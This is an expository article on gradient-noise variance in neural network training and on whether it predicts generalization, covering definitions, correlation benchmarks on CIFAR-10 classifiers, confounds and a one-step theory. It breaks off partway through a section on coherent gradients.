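# Gradient-noise variance as a predictor of generalization in large neural networks

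## What gradient noise is and how its variance is measured

Gradient noise is the random error in each step of a neural network's training. It arises because each step uses only a small sample of the training data, so its direction differs somewhat from the direction that the whole training set would give. Researchers have asked whether the size of this error predicts how well the trained network does on new data. Among trained networks, those whose gradients differ more from example to example often do worse on new data, but training with more noise often yields a better network. These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Both quantities are called gradient noise, so they need separate definitions.

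### Training by stochastic gradient descent

A neural network computes an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels, from an input, such as an image, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer, so a lower loss is better. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Changing every weight slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry therefore lowers the loss.

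Plain gradient descent averages the gradient over all $N$ training examples before each step, which is wasteful when $N$ runs to millions. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a batch of $B$ examples at random, averages their gradients and steps at once:

$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} - \varepsilon \times \text{batch gradient}.$$

The factor $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which takes 391 steps with 50,000 examples and a batch size of 128. Small image classifiers usually train for many epochs, whereas much language-model pretraining goes through its data about once. Optimizers such as Adam, common in language modelling, rescale the step for each weight separately, but they use the same batch gradient, so its noise also affects their steps. Developers score the trained network on a test set of examples not used in training.

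### The variance of a gradient

Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient on every training example separately. Write $g_i$ for the gradient on example $i$ and $G$ for the mean of them all, which is the gradient on the whole training set. The per-example gradient covariance is the matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i-G)(g_i-G)^{\top}.$$

Each diagonal entry of $C$ is the variance of one weight's gradient across examples, and the other entries are the covariances between the gradients of two weights. For a network with a million weights, $C$ has a trillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. The usual summary is the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(C)$, which is the sum of the diagonal entries and is also called "measured gradient variance". It equals the average squared distance between one example's gradient and the mean gradient. Some papers instead report the largest eigenvalue of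 $C$, which is the variance along the direction in which the gradients differ most.

A batch gradient is an average of $B$ per-example gradients, and averaging independent draws divides the variance by their number. The total variance of a batch gradient is therefore $\mathrm{tr}(C)/B$. In *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning*, Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the batch size halved the variance throughout training in the image classifiers they examined. Training code commonly shuffles the data and samples it without replacement, however, so the draws are not independent. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) point out in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* that the variance then scales as $1/B - 1/N$, where $N$ is the size of the training set, and reaches zero when the batch is the whole set. For a batch of 128 out of 50,000, this correction lowers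 the variance by about a quarter of one percent.

Suppose a network has a single weight and a training set of four examples, whose gradients are 1, 3, −1 and 5. The mean is 2. The deviations from it are −1, 1, −3 and 3, and the average of their squares is (1 + 1 + 9 + 9)/4 = 5, so $\mathrm{tr}(C)=5$. If batches of two are drawn with replacement, the variance of their mean gradient is 5/2 = 2.5. Without replacement there are six possible pairs, with means 2, 0, 3, 1, 4 and 2, whose variance is 5/3. If the network had a second weight whose gradient had variance 7, the trace would be 5 + 7 = 12.

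A variance of 5 is large if the mean gradient is 0.1 and small if it is 100. McCandlish and colleagues therefore divide by the squared length of the mean gradient and obtain the gradient noise scale,

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(C)}{|G|^2},$$

which is 5/4 in the example. Its unit is a number of examples. The expected squared error of a batch gradient, relative to the squared length of the true gradient, is the noise scale divided by $B$; at a batch size equal to the noise scale, error and signal are equally strong, and far above it additional examples improve the step very little. Averaged over a training run, the noise scale came to about 900 for MNIST (images of handwritten digits), 2,000 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 30,000 for the much larger photograph collection ImageNet. The purpose of the quantity was to predict the largest batch worth paying for, and its inventors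 state that their argument concerns the speed of optimization and says nothing about generalization.

Other papers invert this fraction. *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) divides the squared mean of each weight's gradient by that gradient's variance, which gives 4/5 in the example. When this signal-to-noise ratio is high, most examples move the weight in the same direction.

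Computing a separate gradient for every example takes a lot of computation, but the variance can also be estimated from batch gradients. Noise increases their average squared length, which is $|G|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(C)/B$. Measuring this at two batch sizes gives two equations with two unknowns, $|G|^2$ and $\mathrm{tr}(C)$. In the example, the average squared length is 9 for single examples and 6.5 for batches of two, and dividing the difference, 2.5, by $1 - 1/2$ recovers the variance of 5. When many processors share a training run, each one computes a gradient on its own part of the batch before they average, so both lengths are available with almost no extra computation. McCandlish and colleagues used this method, with running averages over many steps because single estimates are rough.

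### The noise that training injects

The learning rate appears nowhere in these definitions. $\mathrm{tr}(C)$ belongs to a network and a data set at given weights, and one can measure it on a network that has finished training, or on one that trained with full batches and no noise at all. How hard the noise shakes the weights during training is another matter. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a scale for it:

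$$\text{injected noise} = \varepsilon\left(\frac{N}{B}-1\right) \approx \frac{\varepsilon N}{B}.$$

The derivation replaces the discrete steps of SGD with smooth descent plus continuous random noise. Each step multiplies the batch gradient by $\varepsilon$, so the random part of the step has covariance $\varepsilon^2 C/B$. Smith and Le treat each step as lasting a time $\varepsilon/N$, so one unit of time contains $N/\varepsilon$ steps. If the errors of different steps are independent, their variances add, and the covariance per unit of time is $(N/\varepsilon)(\varepsilon^2 C/B) = (\varepsilon N/B)\,C$. The factor $\varepsilon N/B$ is the injected noise scale. It is about 39 for a learning rate of 0.1, 50,000 examples and batches of 128, and raising the learning rate and batch size tenfold together does not change it. Momentum, a common addition to SGD that carries part of each step into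 the next, multiplies the noise scale by $1/(1-m)$, where $m$ is the fraction carried over, which is a factor of ten at the common setting of $m = 0.9$.

The formula assumes that the error of a batch gradient is roughly Gaussian. Smith and Le examined the gradient of one weight in a small network just after initialization. Its distribution across single examples had two separate peaks, nothing like a Gaussian, but its distribution across batches of 30 images had one peak with a slight skew. They also concede that very large gradients may be more common than in a Gaussian distribution.

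The role of $N$ is less certain than the roles of the other two terms. Smith and Le predicted that the batch size with the best test accuracy would grow in proportion to $N$, and found this in a small network on MNIST once the training set passed about 20,000 images. McCandlish and colleagues looked for a similar dependence in their largest useful batch size and did not find one, but they were measuring training speed, not test accuracy. Within a single data set $N$ is constant anyway, so only the learning rate divided by the batch size can vary.

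Smith and Le use "noise scale" for a quantity that increases with the learning rate and decreases with the batch size. McCandlish and colleagues use the same term for a different quantity, whose formula contains neither and which depends on them only through the weights that training reaches.

### Why the two can move in opposite directions

Measured gradient variance depends on where the weights end up, so it is distinct from the noise an engineer chooses to inject during training. In several experiments, networks trained with more injected noise ended up with lower gradient variance.

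Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with batches of 10 and again with batches of 100. In both runs they used batches of 128 to estimate the trace of the gradient covariance. The trace peaked at 5.56 with training batches of 10, about half the peak of 10.86 with batches of 100. At equal learning rates, the noise variance of the actual training steps was still about five times higher with the smaller batch at the two peaks, because that variance is the trace divided by the batch size. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced the measured variance, lowering the peak of the covariance's largest eigenvalue from 3.30 to 0.68.

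The learning-rate effect also appeared in the two largest settings they tried, an ImageNet classifier and the 2018 language model BERT during fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). They could not vary the batch size in these settings because of memory limits. Both networks are much smaller than current language models, so the inverse relation is well documented only at small scale.

A test by McCandlish and colleagues points to the same conclusion. It is good evidence about the gradient noise scale but only weak evidence about the variance itself. Partway through training, they changed the learning rate, the batch size or both to cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16. The noise scale rose by a factor of 16 and came back down when they restored the settings. This happened in both a classifier of house-number photographs trained with SGD and a small language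 model trained with Adam. However, the noise scale is a fraction, and in their simplified model of the effect its numerator, $\mathrm{tr}(C)$, does not change. In that model, less noise in the updates lets the weights settle nearer to a minimum of the loss, where the mean gradient is shorter, and the fraction grows for that reason alone.

Implicit regularization occurs when the training procedure, rather than a term added to the loss, favors some solutions over others. If noisier training steers networks towards weights with low gradient variance, that is an example of implicit regularization. Noisier training also tends to find solutions with low sharpness, which is how fast the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, the largest curvature of the loss, a common stand-in for sharpness, peaked at 26 with the higher learning rate and at 211 with the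 lower.

### The generalization gap, test performance and signs

The generalization gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy or, in terms of loss, test loss minus training loss. Test performance is the accuracy or loss on the test set. Because test accuracy equals training accuracy minus the gap, the two measures give the same ranking of networks when all the networks fit their training data equally well, but they can disagree otherwise. For example, a network with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy has a gap of 10 points, while a much worse classifier with 80% and 78% has a gap of only 2 points. If the first network also had higher gradient variance, higher variance would be associated with both a larger gap and better test performance.

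In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. They stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01 and discarded those that never reached it. Nearly all the remaining networks had training accuracy above 99%, so in their data a larger gap between training and test accuracy is nearly equivalent to lower test accuracy.

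| Measured gradient variance against | Sign when higher variance goes with worse results on new data | Does this hold when training accuracy differs? |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization gap | Positive | Not necessarily |
| Test accuracy | Negative | Yes |
| Test loss | Positive | Yes |

The sign of every correlation reverses when a signal-to-noise ratio is used instead of a variance. Authors also use terms differently. Smith and Le use "generalization gap" for the difference in test accuracy between small-batch and large-batch training, which doesn't involve training accuracy.

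### What a variance figure depends on

Published variances are seldom directly comparable, because some researchers report the variance of a single example's gradient and others that of a batch, and some sum over the weights while others average. Batch size matters most when a study compares networks trained with different batch sizes. If the experimenters measure each network at its own training batch size, the small-batch networks will look noisier simply because their gradients average fewer examples. With that method, the halving that Jastrzębski and colleagues found would have appeared as a fivefold increase.

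It also matters when the variance is measured. In Faghri and colleagues' runs, the variance fell steadily on MNIST until it was numerically zero, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it rose during training, especially after each scheduled cut in the learning rate. Because those cuts come late, the effect of a lower learning rate can't be cleanly separated from that of longer training in these runs. Jiang and colleagues measured the variance after one epoch and again at the end of training, and only the later measurement was strongly related to the generalization gap.

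The choice of statistic can even affect whether noise appears to grow or shrink relative to signal during training. Liu and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio rose early in training on CIFAR images and stayed high, while McCandlish and colleagues found that noise grew relative to signal over a run, on CIFAR-10 and other data sets. Besides using different set-ups, Liu and colleagues averaged a separate ratio for each weight, while McCandlish and colleagues computed one ratio for the whole gradient. A minority of weights with very consistent gradients can raise the average without much affecting the whole-gradient ratio.

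The hardest dependence to remove is on the scale of the weights. Many networks use units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. If we multiply all the weights of one layer in such a network by ten and divide those of the next by ten, every output stays the same. The gradients of the first layer shrink tenfold, so their variance drops by a factor of 100, and the variance in the second layer grows by the same factor. $\mathrm{tr}(C)$ can thus change greatly while the network's behaviour on new data stays the same. Dinh and colleagues made the equivalent objection to sharpness in 2017. With that objection in mind, Jiang and colleagues folded their normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, into the neighbouring weights before measuring anything. This removes one arbitrary choice of scale but still allows rescaling between layers. Dividing by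 $|G|^2$ only partly solves the problem, since rescaling changes how much each layer counts in both the numerator and the denominator. The weight-by-weight ratio of Liu and colleagues avoids the problem, because rescaling a weight changes its squared mean gradient and its variance by the same factor.

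## Correlation studies across many trained networks

If measured gradient variance predicts generalization, networks with higher variance should tend to have larger generalization gaps. To test this, researchers train hundreds or thousands of networks with different settings, measure the variance and the gap for each, and compare the two rankings. In two such benchmarks on small image classifiers, the correlations had opposite signs, perhaps partly because the networks were trained differently.

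### Kendall's tau and the granulated score

Both benchmarks use Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, which depends only on order. Take every possible pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the higher variance also has the larger gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller one. Then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the variance orders a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs correctly, so a $\tau$ of 0.3 means 65% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

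A single $\tau$ over all networks can mislead. Here are four invented networks that differ in depth (the number of layers) and learning rate:

| Depth | Learning rate | Gradient variance | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Low | 5 | 9 |
| Shallow | High | 6 | 8 |
| Deep | Low | 1 | 4 |
| Deep | High | 2 | 3 |

Each shallow network has a higher gradient-noise variance and a larger generalization gap than each deep one, so the two rankings agree on four pairs. They disagree on the two pairs of equal depth. Kendall's $\tau$ is therefore $(4-2)/6 = 1/3$, a modest positive correlation, even though using the variance to choose a learning rate would give the wrong choice at both depths.

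Jiang and colleagues introduced the granulated score $\Psi$ to expose such cases. A hyperparameter is a setting that the engineer fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the depth. They compute $\tau$ only within groups of networks that differ in one hyperparameter and share all the others, and average over the groups to get a score $\psi_i$ for hyperparameter $i$. The granulated score is the plain average over the $n$ hyperparameters:

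$$\Psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi_i.$$

In the example the score is −1 for the learning rate and +1 for depth, so $\Psi = 0$. The individual $\psi_i$ are also useful, since the zero here is the average of one perfect score and one perfectly wrong one. Jiang and colleagues calculated that, in their data, a measure that combined each network's depth with otherwise random values would reach a $\tau$ of 0.362 but a $\Psi$ of only 0.11.

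### Networks trained to the same loss

The 2,187 networks of Jiang and colleagues cover every combination of seven hyperparameters with three settings each ($3^7 = 2187$). Four belong to the training procedure: batch size (32, 64 or 128), learning rate, optimizer (SGD with momentum, Adam, or RMSProp, which, like Adam, rescales the step for each weight) and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at every step. The other three are depth, width and dropout, which switches off a random share of units during training. All the networks were variants of Network-in-Network, a compact convolutional design. They were trained without data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of the images, because networks trained that way often could not reach the target loss of 0.01.

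The table shows how three measures correlate with the generalization gap. The last column ranks the networks by hyperparameter setting alone, in the direction practitioners expected to reduce the gap (e.g. smaller batches, higher learning rates, more dropout).

| Hyperparameter varied | Final gradient variance | Variance after one epoch | Sharpness | The setting itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.452 | 0.071 | 0.570 | 0.652 |
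| Dropout | 0.119 | 0.378 | 0.148 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.427 | 0.376 | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.141 | −0.517 | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Optimizer | 0.245 | 0.121 | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.432 | 0.221 | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.230 | 0.037 | 0.269 | 0.171 |
| $\Psi$ | 0.292 | 0.098 | 0.516 | – |
| Overall $\tau$ | 0.311 | 0.070 | 0.484 | – |

The variance at the end of training correlated positively with the generalization gap for every hyperparameter, and its overall $\tau$ corresponds to ordering about 66% of pairs correctly. Jiang and colleagues believed that nobody had observed this before. The variance after one epoch was nearly useless as a predictor overall, mainly because deeper networks in this experiment had higher gradient variance early in training but smaller gaps.

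Sharpness did clearly better than gradient variance. The version in the table, which ordered 74% of pairs correctly, measures how far every weight can move, in proportion to its own size, before training error reaches 10%. A shorter distance means a sharper solution. Other versions of sharpness performed closer to gradient variance. One that moves the weights at random instead of in the worst direction had a $\tau$ of 0.365 and a $\Psi$ of 0.315. Several measures based on the size of the weights failed. A well-known theoretical bound that uses the largest singular value of each layer had a $\tau$ of −0.537, so networks with larger bounds usually had smaller gaps.

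Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true generalization gaps plus random error. When the error had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, this ranking had a $\tau$ of 0.438 and a $\Psi$ of 0.256. The final gradient variance is therefore about as informative as a rough direct measurement of the gap by $\Psi$, and somewhat less informative by $\tau$.

The paper's appendix gives weaker figures than these headline ones. When Jiang and colleagues ran the experiment five times, the final variance had a mean $\tau$ of 0.252 and a mean $\Psi$ of 0.221, and the correlation for dropout shrank to 0.004. The mean $\tau$ of the variance after one epoch fell from slightly positive to −0.025. Across the five runs, the $\tau$ of the final variance had a standard deviation of 0.031, ten times that of sharpness, which suggests that their estimates of the variance were rough. In a single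 run on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the final variance had a $\tau$ of only 0.059 and a $\Psi$ of 0.131, with a negative correlation for dropout (−0.186), while sharpness still had a $\tau$ of 0.568 and a $\Psi$ of 0.517. The positive correlation on all seven axes was therefore found only on CIFAR-10, and it was marginal for dropout.

The appendix defines gradient variance without specifying a batch size. Measuring each network at its own training batch size would have inflated the variance of the small-batch networks. Because those networks had smaller generalization gaps, this would have pushed the batch-size correlation towards negative values. The actual correlation was 0.452, which suggests that the variance was measured on single examples or at one common batch size, but doesn't prove it.

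### Networks trained for a fixed number of epochs

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, built a similar benchmark but stopped every run after 100 epochs, whatever its training loss. They trained three kinds of network on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images: again Network-in-Network; SimpleCNN, a plain convolutional network with three layers; and ResNetV2-32, a 32-layer network with shortcut connections between layers. They computed the gradient variance across batches, and their definition also does not specify the batch size.

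Their $\Psi$ differs slightly because they average over all groups of networks at once, without first averaging for each hyperparameter. A hyperparameter with few settings forms many small groups, so it has more influence on the result. In the ResNet runs, for example, weight decay had fewer settings than the learning rate and so counted for more.

The table shows how the final gradient variance and the cross-entropy training loss correlated with the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the ordinary test images.

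| Network and measure | Learning rate varied | Weight decay varied | Overall $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network, variance | 0.035 | −0.198 | −0.306 | −0.103 |
| Network-in-Network, training loss | −0.071 | −0.337 | −0.412 | −0.179 |
| ResNetV2-32, variance | 0.518 | −0.304 | 0.347 | 0.067 |
| ResNetV2-32, training loss | 0.434 | −0.388 | 0.267 | −0.031 |
| SimpleCNN, variance | 0.315 | −0.182 | 0.136 | −0.007 |
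| SimpleCNN, training loss | 0.160 | −0.239 | −0.025 | −0.078 |

Among the Network-in-Network runs, higher variance went with a smaller gap ($\tau$ = −0.306). Jiang and colleagues had found a correlation of nearly the same size but opposite sign, 0.311, on networks of the same family. The ResNet's overall $\tau$ is positive, but its $\Psi$ is close to zero because a strong positive correlation for the learning rate offsets a negative one for weight decay. The weight-decay correlation is negative for all three networks, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found 0.432.

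The $\tau$ between final variance and generalization gap averages 0.059 over the three networks, but in two of them the correlation is quite strong, in opposite directions. According to Nakai and colleagues, Dziugaite and colleagues raised this kind of concern in 2020, when they showed that a measure's apparent reliability can depend strongly on the experimental conditions. Following that work, Nakai and colleagues also took pairs of configurations that differ in one hyperparameter and calculated how often a measure puts their runs in the wrong order, giving less weight to pairs whose gaps are too close to tell apart on a finite test set. An error rate of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For Network-in-Network on corrupted images, many measures had average error rates near or above 0.5 when the learning rate varied and much lower ones when weight decay varied, so a measure with a good overall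 average can still fail at the comparison an engineer needs.

Sharpness also did better in this benchmark, although not every version of it did. The most successful version measures the largest rise in loss per unit of weight change over several step sizes. Its $\tau$ was positive for all three networks: 0.076 for Network-in-Network, 0.446 for the ResNet and 0.525 for SimpleCNN. A simpler version with one step size had a $\tau$ of −0.119 for Network-in-Network.

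Nakai and colleagues also tested a measure related to the gradient noise scale: the ratio of each weight's gradient variance to its squared mean gradient, averaged over the weights. Its $\tau$ was 0.025 for Network-in-Network, 0.081 for the ResNet and 0.145 for SimpleCNN. For the first two networks, dividing by the squared mean gradient removed most of the correlation that the plain variance had, whether positive or negative.

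### Corrupted test images

The benchmark was mainly meant to test whether any measure predicts how accurate a network is on corrupted images. Nakai and colleagues tested every network on CIFAR-10 test images with common corruptions such as added noise, and subtracted its accuracy on these images from its training accuracy. Higher final variance was now associated with a larger gap in all three architectures, with a $\tau$ of 0.21 for Network-in-Network, 0.26 for the ResNet and 0.12 for SimpleCNN. On a second test set, which contains sequences of slightly perturbed images, the values were 0.24, 0.40 and 0.25, respectively.

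Support for the measure is less clear when training accuracy is taken out of the calculation. The correlation ($\tau$) between gradient variance and the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted test images was 0.37 for Network-in-Network, 0.08 for SimpleCNN and −0.31 for the ResNet. Among the ResNets, networks with higher variance tended to lose less accuracy to corruption. Training loss had nearly the same correlations with this drop: 0.31, −0.02 and −0.32.

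Nakai and colleagues then tested the measures for choosing among finished networks. They used each measure to pick one run from each set of candidates. The pick scored 0 if it had the smallest gap between training accuracy and corrupted-test accuracy, and 1 if it had the largest. Random picks averaged 0.394. Five gradient-based measures, two of them forms of gradient variance, averaged 0.221. The best of the five, at 0.135, was the gradient with respect to the input image, which is not a form of gradient variance. The other four averaged about 0.24. Accuracy on held-out clean images scored 0.178 and training loss scored 0.195, and both take little compute. In this task, the gradient-variance family was better than chance but probably no better than training loss. The comparison covered only runs with a training loss of at most 0.01, a limit the experimenters had not set in advance. The score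 also depended only on the gap, and a small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy.

### How the stopping rule could change the sign

A classifier that fits an example with near certainty has almost no gradient on it, so measured gradient variance tends to fall along with training loss. If the networks in a benchmark finish with different losses, ranking them by variance may partly rank them by how closely they fit their training data. Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a fixed loss to avoid a related problem. When they stopped after a set number of steps or epochs, some networks had fitted the data more closely than others, and training loss alone could then predict the generalization gap very well. Their control was good but imperfect, because they estimated the loss from only 100 random batches. The true final losses scattered around 0.01, and even this small scatter correlated with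 the gap at a $\tau$ of 0.149.

When training stops after a set number of epochs, a network that has not finished fitting has higher training loss and higher gradient variance. It may also have a smaller generalization gap because its training accuracy is lower. That would produce a negative correlation between variance and gap even if the variance did not improve generalization. The results of Nakai and colleagues are consistent with this for Network-in-Network, where training loss has a stronger negative correlation with the gap than variance does (−0.412 against −0.306). Their results for weight decay, which limits how closely a network can fit the training data, are also consistent, with both correlations negative in all three networks.

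Jiang and colleagues' appendix has further evidence that the stopping point matters. They analysed their CIFAR-10 networks again at a training loss of 0.1, when the networks fit the training data much less completely. The $\Psi$ of the best sharpness measure fell from 0.516 to 0.256, and its $\tau$ fell from 0.484 to 0.361. Network design, data and hyperparameters were the same in both analyses, so the change comes from where training stopped.

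Still, the stopping rule only may explain why the benchmarks disagree; this has not been established. The ResNets also ran for 100 epochs, yet their overall $\tau$ is positive. Along the learning-rate axis, the ResNets with higher training loss had larger gaps, the opposite of what incomplete fitting would produce, perhaps because a well-chosen learning rate improves both fit and generalization. The two studies also differ in the amount of training data, the hyperparameter ranges and possibly the batch size used to measure the variance. One could test the explanation by ranking the Network-in-Network runs again at equal training loss and checking whether $\tau$ becomes positive.

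The negative correlation is also weak evidence about test performance, because Nakai and colleagues correlated the variance with the generalization gap and did not hold training accuracy constant.

### Confounding by hyperparameters

Even with a perfect stopping rule, a correlation between variance and the generalization gap would have two possible explanations, which Jiang and colleagues set out. Changing a hyperparameter might lower the variance, which might then shrink the gap. Or the change might lower the variance and shrink the gap separately, in which case lowering the variance by other means would not shrink the gap.

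The granulated score does not distinguish these cases. It can identify a measure that only tracks one hyperparameter, such as depth, but the networks within each group still differ by one setting, which can affect both the variance and the gap. The last column of the first results table shows how strong such effects are. For five of the seven hyperparameters, the setting itself predicts the order of the gaps better than the final gradient variance does. For dropout, the setting scores 0.969 and the variance scores 0.119.

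Jiang and colleagues also applied a test from the study of causal inference. For pairs of networks, they measured how much knowing which network has the higher gradient variance reduces the uncertainty about which has the larger generalization gap, once the values of certain hyperparameters are known. For each number of known hyperparameters, they used the choice of hyperparameters that gave the smallest reduction. The final gradient variance removed 7.1% of the uncertainty when no hyperparameters were known, 4.4% when one was known and 3.3% when two were. Sharpness removed 17.4%, 11.5% and 5.4%, and a random number removed well under 0.1% in every case.

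The 3.3% is small but clearly above the level of a random number, so the variance carries some information that no two hyperparameters account for. But controlling for two hyperparameters removes more than half of the information the variance seemed to carry, and it leaves five others uncontrolled. The experimenters stopped at two to limit computation, and the method cannot work if all seven are known, because nothing is left to vary. Comparing networks that share every setting and differ only in their random seed would avoid this problem. Jiang and colleagues trained every configuration five times, but they used the repetitions to check how stable their correlations were.

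### Variance in the outputs of a single network

Another way to hold the hyperparameters fixed is to follow one network through its training. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Variance*, did this with a quantity that they define on the network's outputs. Start from the current weights $\theta$ and let the optimizer take one step with a random batch; call the step $g$. Record the outputs $f(x;\theta+g)$ for an image $x$ (the raw scores for each class, before their conversion to probabilities). Go back to $\theta$ and repeat with other batches. The optimization variance is the spread of these outputs relative to their average squared length:

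$$\mathrm{OV}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x;\theta+g)-\mathbb{E} f(x;\theta+g)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x;\theta+g)\rVert^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over batches. If, say, a network with a single output gave 9, 10 and 11 after steps with three different batches, the numerator would be 2/3, the denominator 302/3, and the optimization variance about 0.007. Without the denominator, according to Zhang and colleagues, the quantity no longer indicates test error, especially early in training.

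Zhang and colleagues averaged the optimization variance over 1,000 training images and plotted it beside test accuracy at each epoch for two kinds of convolutional network, ResNet and VGG, on CIFAR and house-number images. The two curves generally moved in opposite directions, both with correct labels and with some labels scrambled. Scrambled labels can produce "double descent", in which test error falls, rises and then falls again during training. The optimization variance often followed these turns, though not clearly in every network. For LeNet-5, a small network, on MNIST, even brief spikes in the two curves coincided. Zhang and colleagues proposed using the optimization variance to decide when to stop training without setting aside validation data.

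Optimization variance is not the same as gradient variance. Two batches can have very different gradients and yet change the outputs in nearly the same way, which gives a high gradient variance and a low optimization variance. For small steps of plain SGD, the connection is easy to write down. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the numerator is approximately

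$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{B}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(J C J^{\top}\right),$$

with the learning rate $\varepsilon$, the batch size $B$ and the gradient covariance $C$ as before. The factor $J$ ignores gradient differences in directions that leave the outputs unchanged. The factor $\varepsilon^2/B$ means that the quantity also depends on the settings that determine injected noise, so a cut in the learning rate lowers it even if the gradients themselves differ as much as before. This mixture of measured variance and injected noise makes comparisons between networks with different training settings hard to interpret. It is less of a problem within a single run at a constant learning rate, which is where the mirror-image curves come from.

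Time is a confounder in studies that follow one network, however. Test accuracy, training loss, weight norm and gradient size all change during training, so two curves can move together even if they are only weakly related. The matching spikes and the turns of double descent are better evidence than the general trend, because few other quantities would be likely to reverse direction at the same moments. But they show that the measure tracks changes within one network, not that it can rank finished networks against each other.

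### From small classifiers to large models

All these experiments use small convolutional networks on small images. Jiang and colleagues point out that their networks do not resemble those in production, and Nakai and colleagues say their results do not support conclusions about larger data sets, modern training recipes or transformers, the type of network used in current language models. The correlation changes sign between Network-in-Network and a 32-layer ResNet on the same images, so there is little basis for guessing its sign in a network thousands of times larger.

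Larger networks also make this study design harder to carry out. One results table requires hundreds or thousands of complete training runs, which is affordable for CIFAR-10 classifiers but extremely expensive for language models. The generalization gap, which both benchmarks use as their target, also largely vanishes in one-pass training, because each example is new to the network and the training loss is therefore already close to the loss on new data. A study of such models would have to rank them by test loss instead, and neither benchmark's correlations with the gap can substitute for that comparison.

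## What measured gradient variance says about a trained network

The argument that high gradient variance predicts poor generalization can be made precise for a single training step but is weaker for a finished network. If different examples have gradients that point in different directions, a step that lowers the loss on some of them does little for the rest, and presumably little for examples outside the training set. In a finished network, though, the variance also depends on how closely the network fits its training data and on the length of its weight vectors, and either of these could reverse the sign of the correlation between variance and generalization.

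### One step of training

Suppose a network takes one step of plain gradient descent on its $N$ training examples. Write $G$ for the gradient on the training set, $G'$ for the gradient on a test set of the same size, and $\bar g$ for the mean gradient over the whole population of possible examples. If the learning rate $\varepsilon$ is small, the step lowers the training loss by about $\varepsilon |G|^2$ and the test loss by about $\varepsilon\, G\cdot G'$. Liu and colleagues compared the averages of these two quantities over random draws of both sets. The sampling errors of $G$ and $G'$ are independent, so they average out in the product $G\cdot G'$. In $|G|^2$ the error of $G$ multiplies itself and does not average out:

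$$\text{training improvement} = \varepsilon\left(|\bar g|^2+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(C)}{N}\right),\qquad \text{test improvement} = \varepsilon|\bar g|^2.$$

The generalization gap thus grows by $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{tr}(C)/N$ in one step, where $C$ is now the gradient covariance over the population. Liu and colleagues call the test improvement divided by the training improvement the one-step generalization ratio. It equals

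$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1}{N}\cdot\dfrac{\mathrm{tr}(C)}{|\bar g|^2}},$$

so it depends only on the gradient noise scale and the number of examples.

If the mean gradient is 2, the variance is 5 and there are four training examples, the training loss falls by $5.25\varepsilon$ and the test loss by $4\varepsilon$, so the ratio of test to training improvement is 0.76. If the variance is 20, the training loss falls by $9\varepsilon$ but the test loss still falls by $4\varepsilon$, and the ratio drops to 0.44. The extra variance adds an improvement on the training data that doesn't carry over to new data.

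The derivation assumes that the learning rate is very small and that training and test gradients follow the same distribution. The second assumption is exactly true only before the weights have adapted to the training set. Liu and colleagues checked the formula by training small convolutional networks on MNIST with full-batch gradient descent, using training sets of 1,000 to 15,000 images and randomizing up to half of the labels. The predicted and measured ratios were nearly equal early in training. They differed more later, but still correlated strongly after 2,500 epochs. On CIFAR-10 the ratios differed somewhat from the start, but correlated strongly until training began to converge. Liu and colleagues attribute the initial difference to batch normalization (layers that rescale signals using the mean and spread of the current batch).

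The formula describes how fast the gap grows, and a finished network's gap is the sum of that growth over all training steps. A network that has memorized its training set has almost no gradient on any training example, so its gap has stopped growing but may already be very large. The final variance is informative only if it reflects the variance earlier in training, which is a further assumption. One result from Jiang and colleagues' benchmark also fits the theory poorly. The variance after one epoch hardly correlated with the gap, even though the assumption about equal distributions is most plausible at that point.

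### Coherent gradients

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, made a similar argument about directions. Suppose that the network can improve its fit to example $a$ in two equally good ways, one of which also helps example $b$, and that the same is true of $b$. The sum of their gradients is

$$g_{a}+g_{b} = g_{a\text{ only}} + 2g_{\text{shared}} + g_{b\text{ only}}.$$

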